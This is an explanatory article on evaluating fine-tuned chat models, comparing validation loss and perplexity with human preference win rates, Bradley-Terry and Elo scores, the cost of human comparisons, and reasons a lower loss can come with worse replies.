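# Validation Loss and Human Preference in the Evaluation of Fine-Tuned Chat Models

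## What validation loss and human preference comparisons measure

A chat model is a computer program that replies to written messages. Its developers usually train many versions, and they use two kinds of measurement to help choose the best one. Validation loss measures how well a version predicts good replies that someone else has already written. In a preference comparison, a judge, ideally a person, reads replies from two versions and picks the better one. The two measurements sometimes rank the same models differently.

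### Pretraining, fine-tuning and held-out data

Chat models start out as pretrained models. A developer splits a very large collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting model is good at continuing text but much worse at responding to it. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on training with human feedback, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, extending what looks like a list of questions.

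In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts paired with replies of the desired kind and continues training the model on them, still by next-token prediction. In a small exercise that accompanies Lambert's chapter, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and stops. SFT takes much less compute than pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as typically taking several epochs, or passes through the training data. Many developers then add a stage in which the model learns from people's preferences between replies.

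During training, the developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and eventually keeps one. Performance on the training examples is a poor guide to which one to keep, because a model can do well on them by memorising. Developers therefore set aside some prompts and replies before training starts. These form the held-out set, and the reply paired with each held-out prompt is the reference reply. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, split their data by user, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set. A random split could have put near-identical requests from one user in both the training set and the held-out data.

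### Validation loss and perplexity

Suppose a held-out prompt x has a reference reply of N tokens, y₁ to y_N. At each position t the model receives the prompt and the reference tokens before t, and it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss uses only one of these probabilities, the one for the token that actually comes next in the reference reply:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

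The logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 if the model gives every reference token probability 1, and it has no upper limit. For a whole held-out set, N is usually the total number of reply tokens across all examples.

The sum covers the tokens in the reply and leaves out those in the prompt, a practice known as masking. The model is given the prompt, so there is little reason to score how well it predicts it. In a conversation with several turns, a developer can score only the final reply or every reply the assistant gave. Averaging over tokens gives a 500-token reply a hundred times the weight of a 5-token one, and *The Craft of Post-Training* (No Starch Press, 2026) notes that some training software gives each example equal weight instead. Because of these choices, two laboratories could correctly report different losses for the same model on the same conversations.

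Suppose a reference reply has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386. They add up to 4.159, and dividing by four gives a loss of 1.04.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exp(1.04) = 2.83. This means the model predicted this reply about as well as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at each position. Because the exponential function is increasing, ranking checkpoints by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by loss.

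The inverse of the perplexity, 0.354, is the geometric mean of the four probabilities. Explanations often don't specify which mean they are using. The No Starch chapter, for instance, translates a loss of 2.3 into a probability of about 0.1 for the correct token "on average", which is right for the geometric mean but not for the arithmetic mean. If the last probability in the example drops from 0.25 to 0.001, the arithmetic mean falls only from 0.375 to 0.313, but the loss more than doubles, from 1.04 to 2.42, and the perplexity rises to 11.2. A few tokens with very low probabilities can therefore largely determine the loss and perplexity of a whole reply.

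Per-token averages are not directly comparable between models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, because these models divide the same reply into different numbers of tokens. *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, recommends perplexity mainly for comparing models that share a tokenizer. Checkpoints from a single training run always share one, so they can be compared without this problem.

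### Why computing the loss generates no text

In the formula, the model predicts each token from the prompt and the preceding reference tokens, even if it would have generated different ones. At the third position of the example, it receives the prompt and the first two tokens of the reference reply. If it gave a different second token the highest probability, this raises the loss only at the second position, because the next prediction still uses the reference token. This is called teacher forcing, and training uses it too.

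Validation loss is fast to compute because all the reference tokens are known in advance. The model can compute the probabilities for every position in one parallel pass, whereas it would have to generate a reply one token at a time. A developer can therefore compute the validation loss on ten thousand reference replies without having the model generate any text.

Text is generated by a separate procedure called decoding, which uses the model's probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the context and repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, usually after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. *Large Language Models* gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary, in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.95. That could change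 a reply considerably, but it doesn't change the validation loss, which developers ordinarily compute from the unadjusted probabilities.

### Preference comparisons and win rates

In a preference comparison, two models generate replies to the same prompt and a judge decides which reply is better. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public example, a website where a visitor types any prompt and two models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its designers asked for comparisons because they saw no good way to get so many different people to use the same grading scale. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

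Ouyang and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, with a team of about 40 contractors. They compared each of their models with the same baseline, a 175-billion-parameter SFT model chosen because its performance was near the middle of the group, and reported how often the contractors preferred each model's replies to the baseline's. Such results also depend on what raters read before they start and how researchers correct for raters' habits.

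The usual summary is the win rate, with a tie counting as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Suppose people compare model A with model B on 100 prompts, and A wins 54 times, loses 36 times and ties 10 times. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is (54 + 5)/100, or 59%.

The half is a convention, and others exist. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), in which people judged the realism of simulated questions from judges, reports a strict win rate alongside the weighted one. The strict version gives no credit for ties and would put A at 54%. Dropping the ties altogether gives 54 out of 90, or 60%. (The same study also counts a disagreement between raters as a tie, so a "tie" can mean that nobody saw a difference or that people saw opposite ones.)

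Whether ties are counted or dropped matters most when two models are close, because ties are most common then. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 21.1% among closely matched pairs in Chatbot Arena votes. For pairs at the tenth percentile, counting ties as half votes instead of dropping them reduced the measured margin from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the number of judgements needed to detect it nine times out of ten from 186 to 300.

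By that standard, 100 prompts is a small sample. If the prompts were chosen at random, the standard error of A's 59% is about 4.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 68%. A is probably the better model, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on that conclusion.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. People might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, in which case the ranking depends on which model is the baseline. Kargi and Salinas (2026) point out this problem in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. They also point out that win rates barely separate the candidates when the opponent is very strong or very weak, because almost all results go the same way.

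### Bradley-Terry scores and Elo points

With dozens of models, a table of win rates for every pair becomes hard to read, and some pairs will hardly have met. The common solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces to Zermelo in 1929 and to its rediscovery by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives each model a single score s and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference:

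$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

The difference in scores equals the logarithm of the odds that A wins, which in the example is ln(0.59/0.41) = 0.36. The scores have no natural zero because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged.

With only two models, converting the win rate into scores just changes the units. With more, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed votes as probable as possible, so each model's score depends on all its comparisons, including those against opponents it shares with other models. This minimises the average negative log-probability of the votes, much as language-model training does for text. The method assumes that one number per model is enough, which cannot be strictly true if people prefer A to B, B to C, and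 C to A.

Leaderboards usually print the result in Elo points, a unit from chess. Elo's original method updates the ratings after every game. The expected score of A against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where R is the current rating, and a win adds K(1 − E_A) points to A's rating. With K = 32, the value in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), a win between equally rated models is worth 16 points, while a favourite with a 100-point lead gains only about 11.5 for winning and loses about 20.5 for losing. Ratings of this kind depend on the order in which the games happen to come. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, computes both kinds of rating and describes the Bradley-Terry fit as the more robust one when the comparisons are incomplete or unbalanced. Chatbot Arena itself began with Elo's method and later replaced it with Bradley-Terry scores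 on statistical grounds.

Scores are still reported in Elo points despite the change of method. Kargi and Salinas give the usual conversion, 1500 + (400/ln 10) × score, where the 1500 is arbitrary and the multiplier is about 174. A's lead of 0.36 is therefore about 63 Elo points. According to *GenAI Arena* (2024), a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

The Elo difference also depends on how ties are counted. Dropping them increases A's lead to about 70 Elo points, while counting them all as losses for A reduces it to about 28. The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 130. An Elo difference is hard to interpret without knowing how many votes it is based on.

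### The two measures side by side

| | Validation loss | Preference comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | One model, held-out prompts and their reference replies | Two models with their decoding settings, prompts and a judge |
| What the models write | Nothing | A full reply each |
| What comes out | Average negative log-probability per reference token | A vote and, over many votes, a win rate or score difference |
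| Who supplies the standard of quality | Whoever wrote the reference replies | Whoever votes |

The last row matters most for interpreting results. A model gets a low loss by giving high probability to the exact words of the reference reply, which a person may not have written. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, large synthetic datasets now work best for SFT on most tasks. When the held-out replies come from such a dataset, a low validation loss may mainly mean that the model's prose closely resembles another language model's.

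Preference comparisons judge a model by raters' opinions rather than by reference replies. Jurafsky and Martin observe that a preference judgement takes no knowledge of how to do the task, only an opinion about the result. A rater can therefore recognise a reply better than any they could have written, but can also prefer a bad one because it reads well. The two standards can disagree even when the same people supply both. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors wrote reference replies and compared outputs, yet Ouyang and colleagues report that extra epochs of supervised fine-tuning improved human ratings after validation loss had started to get worse.

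*Preference learning made easy* (2025) proves that any evaluation grounded in preferences must be a form of win rate. Here, "grounded in preferences" means that, in the simplest case of a single prompt, the evaluation rises whenever the probability of being preferred rises. The formula for validation loss does not include preferences. Validation loss may still track them closely, but experiments have to establish that.

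Many of those experiments use an automatic judge, either a reward model or a model judge. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to give any reply a numerical score. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade replies or choose between them. Either can produce something that looks like a human win rate even if no person read the replies, so it matters who or what judged the replies behind each result.

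The definitions alone don't let us convert a difference in loss into a difference in win rate. A checkpoint with a loss of 1.00 might beat one with a loss of 1.04 in 59% of comparisons, or in 41%. When does ranking models by validation loss produce the same ranking as human preferences?

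## Why developers report loss instead of human comparisons

Developers often publish the validation loss of a fine-tuned model without finding out whether people prefer its replies. They have good reasons to rely on loss while choosing among dozens of versions, but several of those reasons are weaker once they have settled on one version and want to claim that it gives better replies.

### What makes loss useful during development

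Developers can compute validation loss without generating new replies, so they don't need to recruit raters or write a rubric, and the computing costs little. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 short maths examples took about an hour on hardware that rented for $1.75 an hour. Computing the loss skips the backward pass, which is about half the work in that kind of training, so scoring 10,000 similar examples should cost less than a dollar. Scoring fifty checkpoints on 1,000 held-out examples each would cost about $4. Chat replies are longer than school maths solutions, but even at ten times the length, the total would stay under $50.

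This leaves out the cost of the reference replies, which somebody had to write or generate. But the developer pays for them only once, and usually already has them because they are taken from the fine-tuning data.

Loss is also repeatable. The same model and held-out set give the same number every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. A second round of human voting would turn out somewhat differently, because raters disagree and sampled replies vary. Repeatability makes it easier to find bugs and check another laboratory's figures.

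Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss doesn't guarantee a good choice. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 60 training runs on maths problems and varied the number of held-out examples available for choosing a checkpoint. Going from 32 examples to about 310 raised the test accuracy of the lowest-loss checkpoint by 0.05 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they chose checkpoints by the correctness of generated answers instead, the same increase raised accuracy by 0.32 points. Even with all the examples, the lowest-loss checkpoint was 0.70 points less accurate than the last checkpoint of the run (95% interval 0.09 to 1.37), which a developer can keep without any validation data. These results show that collecting more validation data may not fix a poor selection rule, but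 they are not evidence about people's preferences, because the answers were graded against an answer key.

Loss is also more sensitive than human comparisons. A rater who compares two 500-token replies produces one vote, while a 500-token reference reply yields 500 log-probabilities from each model. Both models also score the same tokens, so much of the noise cancels when the developer subtracts one loss from the other. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measured how well different scores separate good models from bad ones, relative to random variation between training steps. As an alternative to accuracy, it used bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

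These tasks have known correct answers, and no human rater took part. In chat, many of the tokens that contribute to the loss matter little to a reader. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia encountered this problem when they trained a model to edit replies in response to written feedback. The human editors who produced the training data had kept most of the original text, so a model could predict most of an edited reply by copying, and the few tokens that improved the reply contributed little to the average loss. After supervised fine-tuning, the model returned about 30% of replies unchanged, even when the feedback named clear improvements. Wang and colleagues suspect that the token-level loss encouraged this copying.

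Finally, loss tends to change smoothly, so researchers can fit a curve to the losses of several small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a large one. Pass-or-fail scores are often useless for this because small models may fail every item. In *Signal and Noise*, bits per byte gave better predictions for a 13-billion-parameter model on 73.3% of benchmarks. Win rates are also awkward to extrapolate, because they cannot exceed 100% and they change with the opponent. But the curve predicts only loss, so the developer still needs evidence that the predicted improvement would matter to users.

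### A case: LoRA against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, is an example of researchers deliberately choosing loss. Its lead author, John Schulman, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, which relied on human comparisons, so he knew the alternative.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper way to fine-tune. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a small addition to it:

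$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W, and γ is a constant. The inner dimension shared by B and A, called the rank, determines how many new parameters are trained. Thinking Machines wanted to know when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning does.

The supervised experiments used models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and two datasets, Tulu 3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. The researchers varied the rank from 1 to 512 and tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) in every condition, so that a badly chosen setting wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage. The curves show training loss, but the models trained for only one epoch, so each example was new to the model when its loss was measured and memorisation could do little to improve the score.

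High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curves, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank LoRA followed the same line for a while and then fell behind, which Thinking Machines attributes to the small matrices running out of capacity. Large batch sizes also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and LoRA did worse when applied only to the attention layers.

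Thinking Machines used log loss because it wanted general findings about dataset size and parameter count, and it found that log loss "gives clean results and scaling laws" over ranges of both training steps and parameters. Human comparisons would have been impractical for its study of learning rates. The researchers tried a range of rates on 14 models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and fitted a formula that predicts the best rate from the model's size and family. According to the fit, LoRA needs a rate 9.8 times as high as full fine-tuning. Even five rates per model and method would have produced 140 fine-tuned models, many of them nearly identical, which human raters could not realistically have ranked.

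The experiments support the claim that LoRA can fit these datasets as well as full fine-tuning from the same number of examples. Loss measures this directly, because the claim is about learning to predict text. The article uses broader wording when it concludes that LoRA "performs the same as full fine-tuning" on small and medium-sized instruction-tuning datasets. A reader who builds chatbots could easily take this to cover the quality of the replies, which the experiments didn't test. Two models can have the same average loss while one is better at facts and the other at formatting, and people may well prefer one of them.

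The article's reinforcement-learning experiments involved generated text, but their reward was the correctness of answers to maths problems. Thinking Machines also cites an earlier paper in which evaluations of sampled text gave a similar tenfold ratio between learning rates. This makes the learning-rate advice more credible, but it doesn't show whether people would notice a difference between a LoRA chat model and a fully fine-tuned one.

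### What fine-tuning services print

Many developers never deliberately choose a metric, because their software already shows them the loss. Cohere, which sells language models, offered fine-tuning until it deprecated the feature on September 15, 2025. Cohere's *Understanding the Chat Fine-tuning Results* describes the two numbers that customers saw: the loss, and the share of words in their data that the model predicted correctly. Each appeared with its change since the start of training, such as −0.56 for the loss. Cohere also explained that a loss of around 11 means random performance. A model would get that loss by guessing evenly among about 60,000 tokens.

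On the same page, Cohere advised customers that a chat model's outputs are "often best evaluated qualitatively" and that they would still have to judge whether the model "feels right". Cohere's older *Understanding the Generate Fine-tuning Results*, written for a text-generation product, gives similar advice and a worked example. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, a model's average log-likelihood on five lines from *Hamlet* rose from −2.99 to −1.12, so its perplexity fell from about 20 to about 3. Cohere correctly concluded that fine-tuning had made Shakespeare's text more likely under the model, and did not claim that the model could write a decent soliloquy.

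Amazon Web Services' *Metrics for fine-tuning large language models in Autopilot* covers a service that fine-tunes a model automatically, with cross-entropy loss as the default objective. Customers can view the training loss, validation loss and perplexity. AWS says a lower perplexity indicates "a better understanding of the language and context", which is more than the formula can support. The service also reports ROUGE scores, which count the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text. Unlike loss and perplexity, ROUGE requires the model to generate text, but it still measures resemblance to the reference, and nobody judges whether the text is any good.

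Defaults like these help explain why so many reports include loss, but they are not evidence that loss measures chat quality. Cohere displayed loss but told its customers to look at other measures too.

### What human comparisons would cost

Suppose people really do prefer a new checkpoint to a baseline, with a true win rate of 50% plus a margin δ. For now, ignore ties. After n independent comparisons, the standard error of the measured win rate is about 0.5/√n. A two-sided 5% test detects a difference when the measured margin exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true margin has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for n gives

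$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\,\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

Halving the margin δ quadruples the number of comparisons needed. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* uses 2.63/δ² instead of 1.96/δ², which takes a third more comparisons but raises the chance of detecting the margin to 90%.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) estimates that a human preference judgement costs about $1.30. It divides the crowdworker costs of a 2022 project, at least $60,000, by the number of samples the project produced. The estimate covers only labour, and it is only a rough guide to the cost of comparing two answers, because people in that project were trying to provoke models into harmful replies. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato et al., 2025), a simple choice between two long replies to a difficult question about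 a document took an average of 419 seconds.

The table applies both figures to a sweep in which raters compare each of 50 checkpoints with the same baseline.

| True win rate | Comparisons per checkpoint | Comparisons for 50 checkpoints | Cost at $1.30 each | Hours at 419 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 196 | 9,800 | $12,700 | 1,140 |
| 55% | 785 | 39,250 | $51,000 | 4,570 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 245,000 | $318,500 | 28,500 |

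The middle row is probably the most realistic for a developer looking for a modest improvement. It amounts to more than two years of full-time work for one person, while computing the losses would cost a few dollars.

Raters can work faster on easier material. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes per preference pair, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the 39,250 judgements in the middle row would cost between about $4,000 and $27,000. But the project's annotators could use search engines and language models, and they discarded pairs they couldn't decide, which someone comparing two similar checkpoints can't do. The team had fewer than 20 annotators and produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week, so 39,250 would have taken 13 to 20 weeks. Few developers would delay a training project that long to choose a checkpoint.

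Expert judgement is far slower. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals compare documents, spreadsheets and other work products from models and human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the average as 109 minutes. GDPval needed nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and Patwardhan and colleagues list the expense among its limitations. At 109 minutes per comparison, the number of comparisons in the middle row of the table would take about 71,000 hours.

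Real studies also need more comparisons than the simple formula suggests:

- With ties at the 21% rate typical of closely matched pairs in Chatbot Arena, raters would have to make about 995 comparisons to produce 785 decisive votes.
- Several votes on one prompt are worth less than the same number of votes on different prompts, because some prompts simply suit one model. With five votes per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the required number rises by 80%.
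- Fifty separate 5% tests would produce two or three false alarms on average even if every checkpoint were exactly as good as the baseline. The standard correction for this (a Bonferroni adjustment) raises the requirement at a 55% win rate from 785 to about 1,700 per checkpoint.

Researchers would also need many comparisons to show that two methods perform equally well. Showing that LoRA's win rate against full fine-tuning lies between 48% and 52% would take about 5,400 comparisons for a single pair of models, even if the two were equally good.

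Better planning can reduce the cost of human comparisons. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Google Research that ranked models with about 7% to 22% of the full comparison budget. The method stops comparing two models once the evidence is strong enough, favours prompts on which raters are likely to have a clear preference, and uses a sorting algorithm to avoid comparing every pair. If the same savings applied to the middle row, the sweep would cost roughly $3,600 to $11,200.

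*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* proves that when the difference between two models is spread evenly over all kinds of prompts, no way of distributing the votes does substantially better than sampling prompts in proportion to how common they are. This is compatible with the Google result, because the Google method gains from prompt selection only when preferences vary from prompt to prompt. Two neighbouring checkpoints may differ slightly on all kinds of prompts, in which case most of the saving in votes would have to come from stopping early and skipping unnecessary pairs.

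A language-model judge would be much cheaper than human raters, at one or two cents per pair in Banerjee and colleagues' accounts. This lower cost is a major reason such judges have replaced people in many evaluations.

### When the number becomes the final result

These costs are a strong reason to use loss to narrow down 50 checkpoints, much as Google's developers used perplexity to iterate quickly on the chatbot Meena in 2020. They are a weaker reason to rely on loss at the end of a project, when only one or two candidates remain. At $1.30 and 419 seconds each, 785 comparisons between the chosen model and its predecessor cost about $1,000 and take 91 hours. A company that advertises a better chatbot can usually afford that. If the judges have to be lawyers or engineers who spend nearly two hours on each comparison, the same test takes about 1,400 hours, and the expense is a more convincing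 reason not to run it.

Some researchers already distinguish between using validation loss as a diagnostic and using it as evidence of what a model can do. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, fine-tuned three models to repair scientific software. They report validation loss and token accuracy as diagnostics that "measure prediction of the demonstrations". To test repair ability, they applied each proposed fix, built the program and ran its numerical checks. On one plasma-physics code, fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average repair score from 0.31 to 0.50. These automated checks suit a claim about software repair, but they did not collect human preferences.

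Wang and colleagues likewise used different measures at different stages. They chose the reward model checkpoint from step 80 of 94, which had the lowest validation loss. That loss measures how well the reward model predicts which of two edits is better, whereas SFT uses a token-level loss. They also selected checkpoints by scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a GPT-4 model graded. People compared replies only at the end, when three annotators judged the replies to each of 50 prompts to test whether the feedback-and-edit system improved on the original model. On the 44 usable prompts, the system's reply was better 16 times, worse 7 times and about the same 21 times.

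Counting each tie as half a win, the win rate is 60%. Wang and colleagues call the system effective, and they may be right, but if neither version were better, wins and losses would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 7 about 9% of the time. CH-Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with 263 human comparisons spread over seven models. One model finished 109 Elo points behind the winner, which corresponds to losing to it about 65% of the time, yet the 95% interval for the gap included zero.

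Small human studies often end without a clear winner, which may be another reason loss is attractive as a headline result. A developer can print losses of 1.04 and 1.00 side by side without an error bar, and the second model looks clearly better. An affordable human study of the same two models might produce a win rate of 53%, with an interval from 47% to 59%. Only the human study measures what people prefer, even though its result looks weaker.

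## How a lower loss can come with worse replies

There are at least five reasons why a checkpoint with a lower validation loss can give worse replies.

### One reference among many good replies

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep pasta from sticking. There are many good answers, and the held-out set contains one of them, called the reference. Model A spreads its probability evenly over twenty good replies, including the reference, which therefore gets a probability of 0.05. Model A's total loss is −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Model B gives the reference a probability of 0.10 and spreads the other 0.90 over replies with bad advice. Its total loss is lower, at 2.30 nats, although nine in ten of its replies are bad.

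Model B could get a lower loss on one prompt by luck. It can do so over thousands of prompts only if it can predict which of the good wordings the reference writer will choose. It often can, because writers have habits. If the writer always gives a one-sentence answer followed by bullet points, a model can reduce its loss a lot by learning that pattern, even if it learns nothing about the subjects of the prompts.

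A model that matched the reference writers perfectly would have the lowest possible expected loss. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows this by writing the loss as a constant plus the KL divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the data and the model's probabilities. If the references were all good, a perfect imitator would therefore be a good chatbot. But real models are imperfect, and the KL divergence doesn't reflect which mismatches matter to a reader. The OpenAI study *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) similarly points out that maximum likelihood doesn't distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.

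Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, prove this complaint correct for tasks that have several correct answers but only one demonstration per question. In their counterexample, each question has two correct answers and one wrong one. A sound model gives each correct answer a probability of 1/2. The other models give 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. These models cover every possible choice of which correct answer gets 5/8 on each question, so one of them gives 5/8 to the demonstrated answer on every training question. Its training loss is 0.47, lower than the sound model's 0.69, but it is wrong a quarter of the time.

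Validation loss would detect this failure. On new questions the rival favours the demonstrated answer only half the time, so its expected loss is 1.27. But Dhanakshirur and colleagues also make a more general point that applies to held-out data. Two models that give the reference reply the same probability, say 0.5, have the same loss on it, even if one puts the remaining probability on sound paraphrases and the other puts it on errors.

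The reference may also be a poor reply. Stiennon and colleagues found this with a popular dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles, which uses the news sites' "highlights" as reference summaries. Their raters gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Some of the gap was due to length, but the opening sentences still scored slightly higher, at 5.68, after correcting for length.

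The researchers then examined the 20 cases out of 143 in which raters preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because the writer expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information that wasn't in the article. A model fine-tuned on these highlights can lower its loss by learning to add unsupported details.

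A summary can also score higher on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, by sharing the reference's faults. To test optimizing for ROUGE, Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from a supervised model, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score and had people judge the results. As the number of samples grew, quality improved at first and then declined. When they selected summaries with a reward model instead, quality peaked later and at a substantially higher level.

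ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. Between two summaries from supervised models, it agreed with the raters' choice about 57% of the time. Between two summaries from a model trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The log-probability that a supervised model gave to each summary did no better on those pairs, while the reward models agreed with raters 62% of the time. (That log-probability is not a validation loss, because it scores generated summaries instead of references.)

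Validation loss is sensitive to word order, whereas ROUGE scores hardly change when a summary's sentences are in a different order. But neither measures whether a reply is better than the reference. In the same study, people preferred one model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references 61% of the time. Moving probability from those references to the preferred summaries would have increased the loss.

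### Confidence that helps the reply and hurts the loss

In a ten-token reply, nine tokens might have only one acceptable value, for example because they spell out a name and a date, while the tenth could be any of several words, such as "big" or "large". The table compares a cautious model with one whose probabilities are sharper.

| | Cautious model | Sharpened model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each determined token | 0.7 | 0.9 |
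| Probability of the reference's word at the free choice | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Chance of sampling all nine determined tokens | 4% | 39% |

The sharpened model is almost ten times as likely to get the name and date right, but its loss is 50% higher. The free choice accounts for 6.2 of its 7.2 nats of loss because the reference uses "big" and the model gives "large" a much higher probability, which is a harmless difference.

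The cautious model's uncertainty about the name and date is unnecessary in this example, but sharpening can improve replies even when the uncertainty is justified. Suppose a model has two candidates for a fact, and in such cases the likelier candidate is correct 70% of the time. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives that candidate a probability of 0.7. Sampling from those probabilities produces the correct answer 58% of the time, because the model sometimes picks the other candidate when the likelier one is correct. If the model gives the likelier candidate a probability of 0.95 instead, the expected loss rises to 0.93, but the sampled answer is correct 68% of the time.

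*Know When You're Wrong* describes the advantage of the lower-loss model, which is that log-likelihood training encourages calibration, a match between the model's probabilities and how often its answers are correct. Developers can use calibrated probabilities to flag doubtful answers, but a user who sees only one sampled reply doesn't benefit in the same way.

A developer can often get the benefits of sharpening by lowering the temperature instead of retraining. If the remaining 0.3 at each determined position belongs to a single wrong token, a temperature of about 0.39 raises 0.7 to 0.9, and the cautious model also gets all nine tokens right 39% of the time. With greedy decoding, both models would get them right every time. So this mechanism matters most when a developer compares checkpoints at a fixed, fairly high temperature. It may partly explain why human ratings can keep improving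 after validation loss starts to rise.

### Failures that barely change the average

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a much more extreme case. Translated to chat, it starts with a good model p and a useless model q that produces random tokens. Before each reply, a combined system uses the good model with a probability of 1% and the useless one with a probability of 99%. Almost every reply is gibberish. But for any reference reply y to a prompt x, the combined system's total loss satisfies

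$$-\ln\left[0.01\,p(y \mid x) + 0.99\,q(y \mid x)\right] \;\le\; -\ln p(y \mid x) + \ln 100$$

This is because the combined system gives any reply at least one hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.61, so the loss rises by at most 4.61 nats per reply, or about 0.009 nats per token for a 500-token reply. If the good model has a loss of 1.00, the combined system has a loss of about 1.01, which still scores better than an ordinary chatbot's 1.04.

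Teacher forcing keeps the penalty small. Suppose the good model gives the first reference token a probability of 0.35, while the useless one gives each of 50,000 tokens a probability of 0.00002. Seeing that first token changes the odds that the reply will be noise from 99 to 1 in favor to about 177 to 1 against. From then on, the combined system predicts the reference almost as well as the good model alone. The failure therefore mainly affects the loss on the first token, and averaging over the reply dilutes it. In a ten-token reply, the same failure would add 0.46 per token, which a developer would probably notice.

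Rarer failures are more realistic and even harder to detect from the loss. If a model produces gibberish in 1% of its replies and is otherwise good, its loss rises by about 0.01 nats per reply, or 0.00002 nats per token for a 500-token reply. A company serving a million replies a day would send users about ten thousand replies of gibberish, yet the model's validation loss would look unchanged.

Theis and colleagues also give the opposite example, for image models. A lookup table of stored training images produces convincing pictures but assigns very low likelihood to new ones. Similarly, a chatbot that chose from a few thousand well-written stock replies might please its users, but it would give almost any new reference reply a probability of zero.

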